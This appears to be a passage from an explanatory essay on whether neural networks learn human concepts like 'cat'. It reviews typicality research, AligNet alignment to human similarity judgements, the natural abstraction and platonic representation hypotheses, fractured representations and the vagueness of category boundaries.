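Even a correctly identified link between a feature and the "cat" score may not be part of the concept of a cat. If cats often appear on sofas in the training photographs, a sofa feature raises the score just as a fur feature does, and the weights do not show that only the fur belongs to the cat. The chat models that Vo and colleagues tested had a different problem. They had learned how many legs animals usually have, which is part of the concept, but they gave that number even when the picture showed a different one.

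### How people represent categories

People don't treat all cats alike, so it would be unfair to expect a network to do so. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) describes the typicality effect, in which people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Eleanor Rosch and other psychologists established the effect in the 1970s. People largely agree on these judgements, as *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) notes in a review of the evidence. They also confirm more quickly that a typical member belongs to the category, recall it more often, and more readily generalise from it to the whole category. Typical members also make a concept easier to learn, according to work by Rosch and colleagues cited in *Do language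 models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021).

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes prototype theory, in which people group things by similarity and represent a concept by a typical or average member. In exemplar theory, people instead compare a new animal with the individual members they remember.

A simplified example shows how the theories differ. Suppose someone has seen five cats, with coat lengths of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 0 on some scale, where 0 is a Sphynx. The average length is 4. Let the similarity between two coats whose lengths differ by d be e^(−d).

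| New cat | Similarity to the average | Total similarity to the five remembered cats |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat (5) | 0.37 | 2.74 |
| Hairless (0) | 0.02 | 1.03 |

Both theories rate the hairless cat as less typical than the ordinary cat. The ordinary cat scores 20 times as high under the prototype theory, but less than 3 times as high under the exemplar theory, because a single remembered Sphynx contributes almost all of the hairless cat's total. Without that memory, the hairless cat would score below 0.04 under either theory.

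An image classifier resembles both. Its last layer has one set of weights per label, which works rather like a prototype, and the rare training pictures it memorises can act as exemplars. Neither helps much with a subtype unlike anything in the training set. People can recognise an unfamiliar breed because they also know other things, such as how cats move and how animals in general vary.

### Do networks struggle with the same cats?

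If networks have the same kind of concept as people, they should do worse on category members that people find less typical. *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* found that classifiers could predict people's ratings from ordinary photographs without being trained on such ratings. But the match is far from complete. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* describes the correlations in earlier research as modest. Inbar (2025) compared 15 models of people's typicality judgements and found that even the best one fell well short of the noise ceiling, a limit set by how well people agree with one another.

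These studies compare ratings, while the BREEDS experiments come closer to testing the errors themselves. Networks did worst on subtypes only distantly related to those they were trained on, which resembles a typicality gradient. But what is typical for a network depends on its training set, so a tabby would be atypical for a detector trained only on Sphynxes.

People and networks also differ in how they handle the least typical members of a category. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird, but they still get it right. An ordinary classifier performs the same calculation for every picture, so it can't take longer over a difficult one. Its nearest equivalent to hesitation is a drop in confidence, but in Su and colleagues' tests on unseen subtypes, confidence fell much less than accuracy. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023)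 found that language models that fill in missing words became less certain as members became less typical, whereas those that predict the next word became more certain.

A stricter comparison asks whether people and networks get the same individual pictures wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) does this with error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

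$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{chance}}}{1 - c_{\text{chance}}}$$

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 90% of pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.5. A κ of 1 would mean that they miss exactly the same pictures. Correcting for chance matters because two accurate observers agree on most pictures even if they work in different ways. None of these studies reports error consistency for cat breeds. When recognising objects in unusual poses, people under time pressure were about as accurate as networks but made different mistakes, which suggests that people and networks can have similar scores but different concepts.

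### Training on human judgements of similarity

In *AI's vision problem*, Robbins attributes the difference to how networks learn. A classifier only has to find patterns that lead to the right label, so training does not teach it how cats relate to dogs or elephants. Robbins suggests that this is why many systems, unlike people, would mistake a Sphynx cat for an elephant, but reports no test of this claim.

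Networks pick up some of these relations anyway. Peterson et al. (2018) found that classifiers' representations predicted people's similarity judgements surprisingly well but missed some of their structure, and that a simple mathematical transformation of the representations improved the match. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff et al., 2024) builds on this approach to change the networks themselves, using a three-step method called AligNet.

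They began with a large vision-language model and 4.7 million human judgements about 1,854 objects. For each judgement, a person chose the odd one out of three pictures. The researchers fitted a transformation that brought the model's measures of similarity between pictures into line with these choices, including how divided people were. This gave them a "teacher" model that could imitate human judgements on new pictures.

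Next, they used the teacher to sort ImageNet's training pictures into clusters, and drew sets of three with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. If S_ij is the similarity between pictures i and j, and τ is a temperature, the teacher's probability that i and j belong together is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{e^{S_{ij}/\tau} + e^{S_{ik}/\tau} + e^{S_{jk}/\tau}}$$

Suppose a cat and a dog have a similarity of 2, and each has a similarity of 1 to an elephant. With a temperature of 1, the probability that the elephant is the odd one out is 58%.

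Finally, they trained other networks to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights. In this form of distillation, a network copies similarities between pictures instead of labels.

To test the networks, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people on sets of three pictures. Some sets came from broadly different categories, some from within one category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another. The table shows how often each network agreed with the majority of people, before and after the extra training. Random guessing would agree 33% of the time.

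| Observer | Broadly different categories | Within one category | Two from one category, one from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet's labels | 36.1% → 67.7% | 46.0% → 60.0% | 88.7% → 94.0% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 57.4% → 68.6% | 57.7% → 62.2% | 89.7% → 93.5% |
| SigLIP, a vision-language model | 46.9% → 68.5% | 53.4% → 60.9% | 82.0% → 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extra training | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
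| One person, compared with the others | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |

Before the extra training, the network trained on labels was good at telling which two pictures shared a category but barely better than guessing at how broad categories relate. For example, its representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. After the training, they were closer to those of other animals. The networks' uncertainty also became more like people's. For sets of pictures from broadly different categories, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to between roughly 0.4 and 0.5.

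This also improved recognition. When networks had one labelled picture per category to learn from, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. On ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because they fooled a network, every network's accuracy rose, by up to 9.5 points. Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted new last layers to the BREEDS training pictures. Every network became more accurate on the other subtypes in all four tasks, including Living-17, but the paper shows the size of these gains only in charts.

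The BREEDS gains do not show that the method helps with breeds a network has never seen. The extra training used ImageNet pictures, and BREEDS takes both its seen and unseen subtypes from ImageNet, so a network could have learned from the teacher that Persians resemble tiger cats before anyone tested it on them.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the human judgements. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with a teacher they had not adjusted to match people. In the tests with one labelled picture per category, the control produced most of the gain, so copying a strong model accounts for much of the benefit. The human judgements added a small but statistically significant improvement. They may matter more on BREEDS, since some of the trained networks did better than the teacher on Entity-30.

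Matching human judgements more closely does not always improve a network. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that these judgements contain contradictions and may differ between individuals and cultures.

### Will different learners settle on the same categories?

AligNet teaches networks human categories, but some researchers expect networks to learn similar ones on their own. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world contains compact summaries that help predict many things at once, that people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries, and that a wide range of learners will find nearly the same ones. "Cat" is a plausible example, because knowing that an animal is a cat helps predict its diet, its skeleton and the noises it makes. In a weaker version of the hypothesis, the stock of useful concepts is limited, but different learners may learn different concepts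 from it.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, proved when one learner's concept must be expressible in terms of another's. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, and let Λ be a concept that a learner uses to explain what they have in common. Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions. The two parts must be independent once Λ is known, and each part alone must be enough to work out Λ:

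$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The temperature of a gas is a good example. Measuring either of two separate regions is enough to find it, and once it is known, the details of one region give almost no further information about the other.

The proof starts with a second learner who explains the same two parts with a different concept, Λ′, that also makes them independent. Λ′ must then contain everything the parts share. Since either part reveals Λ, the parts share Λ, so anyone who knows Λ′ can work out Λ. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents guarantee such a translation, and showed that both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

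Whether "cat" qualifies depends on the choice of parts. If the parts are the front and back halves of one cat, either half may be enough to show that the animal is a cat, but the halves are not independent given "cat", because a striped front makes a striped back more likely. The concept that explains both halves has to include the coat, which makes it closer to "tabby" than to "cat". Two large groups of randomly chosen cats would work better, because each group would show roughly what cats are like in general. Similarly, in one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, each of two long series of rolls shows the bias of a die.

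The theorem also assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the parts. A person who knows Sphynxes and a network trained without them would make different predictions about the next cat, so the theorem does not guarantee that their concepts match. An ordinary classifier doesn't predict parts of the world from one another at all.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements showing that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly agree on which things are similar. The paper suggests that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and names this hypothesis after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

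*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says that researchers have not agreed on what the models converge towards and that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the measurements. According to a summary in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as the number of possible correlations grows.

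Shared design can also make models look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612, so training had made them less alike. This result may not apply to vision models, but it shows why high similarity scores should be compared with those of untrained networks.

Models could also converge on something other than human categories. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a model's size and design had essentially no effect on how closely its measures of similarity between images matched people's judgments, but the training data and loss function mattered much more. By this measure, networks represented animals and food well, but not sports or royalty.

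### Right answers from a fractured inner structure

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) doubt that better performance necessarily means better representations. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled" representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be separate interfere with each other. A fractured cat detector might have separate mechanisms for the ears of striped cats and white cats, neither of which works on a hairless cat.

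Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. The network receives a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. People on a website called Picbreeder bred such networks by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked, without a fixed goal, and one line of descent produced a network that drew a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network of the same layout to reproduce that skull by ordinary gradient descent, and the two pictures looked identical.

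Internally, the bred network represented the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and reused the same information for both sides, while the trained network had no such symmetry until its final layer. The researchers could open the skull's mouth or make it wink by changing a single weight in the bred network, but the same kind of change in the trained network produced meaningless distortions.

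They also give examples from large models. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator from March 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures suggest that a model can have an ability in one context and lack it in another. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, which could mean that its mechanisms had merged or only that its training examples included more of the cases GPT-3 got wrong.

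The skull experiment shows that correct outputs do not guarantee an orderly inner structure, but it is much weaker evidence about cat detectors. Training on one picture does little to push a network towards general rules, whereas a classifier trained on a million photographs has to reuse features to some extent. Kumar and colleagues accept that more examples might unify a fractured representation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes encouraging this during training by adding a loss that rewards regular patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks.

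### What the hypotheses predict about missed cats

None of these works makes predictions about cat breeds, but each hypothesis suggests some.

| Hypothesis | Prediction about missed cats |
|---|---|
| Natural abstraction | Networks with enough varied experience form nearly the same category as people, and learning one odd breed helps with others. |
| Platonic representation | Larger and better models miss fewer cats, and increasingly miss the same ones. |
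| Fractured representation | Networks miss rare cats even when these share features with familiar ones, and learning one odd breed helps little with others. |

All three are compatible with networks doing worse on unseen subtypes, so that result doesn't distinguish between them. It is more informative to test whether learning spreads from one subtype to another. Su and colleagues' networks did better on unseen subtypes when the same number of training pictures covered more subtypes. The networks must therefore have learned something that applied beyond the subtypes they were trained on, which counts against extreme fracture. But some of the gain may have come from unseen animals that resembled one of the additional subtypes, and even with four subtypes per category, the networks still got more than half of the answers wrong.

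The prediction that models will miss the same cats has less support. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50s often disagreed about unusual pictures, even though they had the same design and training set. This doesn't refute the platonic hypothesis, which concerns larger models. Larger models recognise more unusual pictures, as the hypothesis predicts, but the variety of their training data explains much of the improvement. Two models could also represent familiar cats in the same way and still disagree about a Sphynx.

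The fractured hypothesis is difficult to test from outputs alone, because a fractured network can give the right answers wherever it has enough examples. Units that respond to only some cats don't prove fracture either, because the tool used to find them can create such gaps. A more direct test would be to train a detector to recognise Sphynxes as cats, then measure its recall on another hairless breed, such as the Donskoy. If recall rose as much for that breed as for Sphynxes, the network would probably be using one mechanism for both. None of the works discussed here reports such a test.

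### Where does "cat" end?

A defender of the network could reply that it has not made a mistake. Suppose that every cat in the training set has fur. The labels then fit the rules "domestic cat" and "furry domestic cat" equally well. Rejecting a hairless Sphynx is an error under the first rule but correct under the second, so the network may have learned a slightly different concept perfectly instead of learning "cat" badly. Räz raises the same problem for researchers who try to identify a network's concepts. Knowing only some of the things a concept applies to does not settle which concept it is, whether the network is learning our concept or researchers are identifying the network's.

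More pictures can even make the wrong rule look better. If one cat in 1,000 is hairless, the chance that n randomly chosen cats all have fur is 0.999ⁿ under the first rule and 1 under the second. The labels therefore favour the narrower rule by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.999^n}$$

which is 3.7 for 1,300 pictures and about 670 for 6,500. A learner that assumed random sampling would have good reason to conclude that "cat" excludes hairless animals. The conclusion would be wrong if the Sphynxes were missing only because nobody had searched for them, but the labels contain no information about how people chose the pictures.

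People do not always agree on boundaries either. Ilievski and colleagues describe an experiment by the linguist William Labov in which people called the same object a cup, a bowl or a vase depending on whether they imagined it with soup or flowers. Languages also divide colours into different numbers of categories, and Räz discusses research that explains these divisions as a trade-off between accurate communication and a small vocabulary. Other concepts change over time. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives the example of "smartphone", a concept that did not exist a century ago, and contrasts such concepts with natural kinds like the chemical elements, which are supposed to exist independently of human goals.

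What counts as a cat depends partly on the purpose. A wildlife survey may want to count European wildcats and exclude pets, while an animal shelter wants the reverse. Some of the cats that Su and colleagues' network missed may have been small wild cats, which its five labels for domestic cats were not clearly meant to cover. Toy cats, cartoon cats and statues of cats raise the same difficulty. Whoever defines the task has to decide which of these count, and a miss may show only that the labels left the decision open.

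This defence does not work for Persians or Sphynxes. People who use the word "cat" agree that both are cats, even if the training pictures left that open. The example pictures in BREEDS left the category just as open for the paid workers, who still sorted new subtypes almost as well as familiar ones. This is probably because they already had a good idea of which differences between animals matter.
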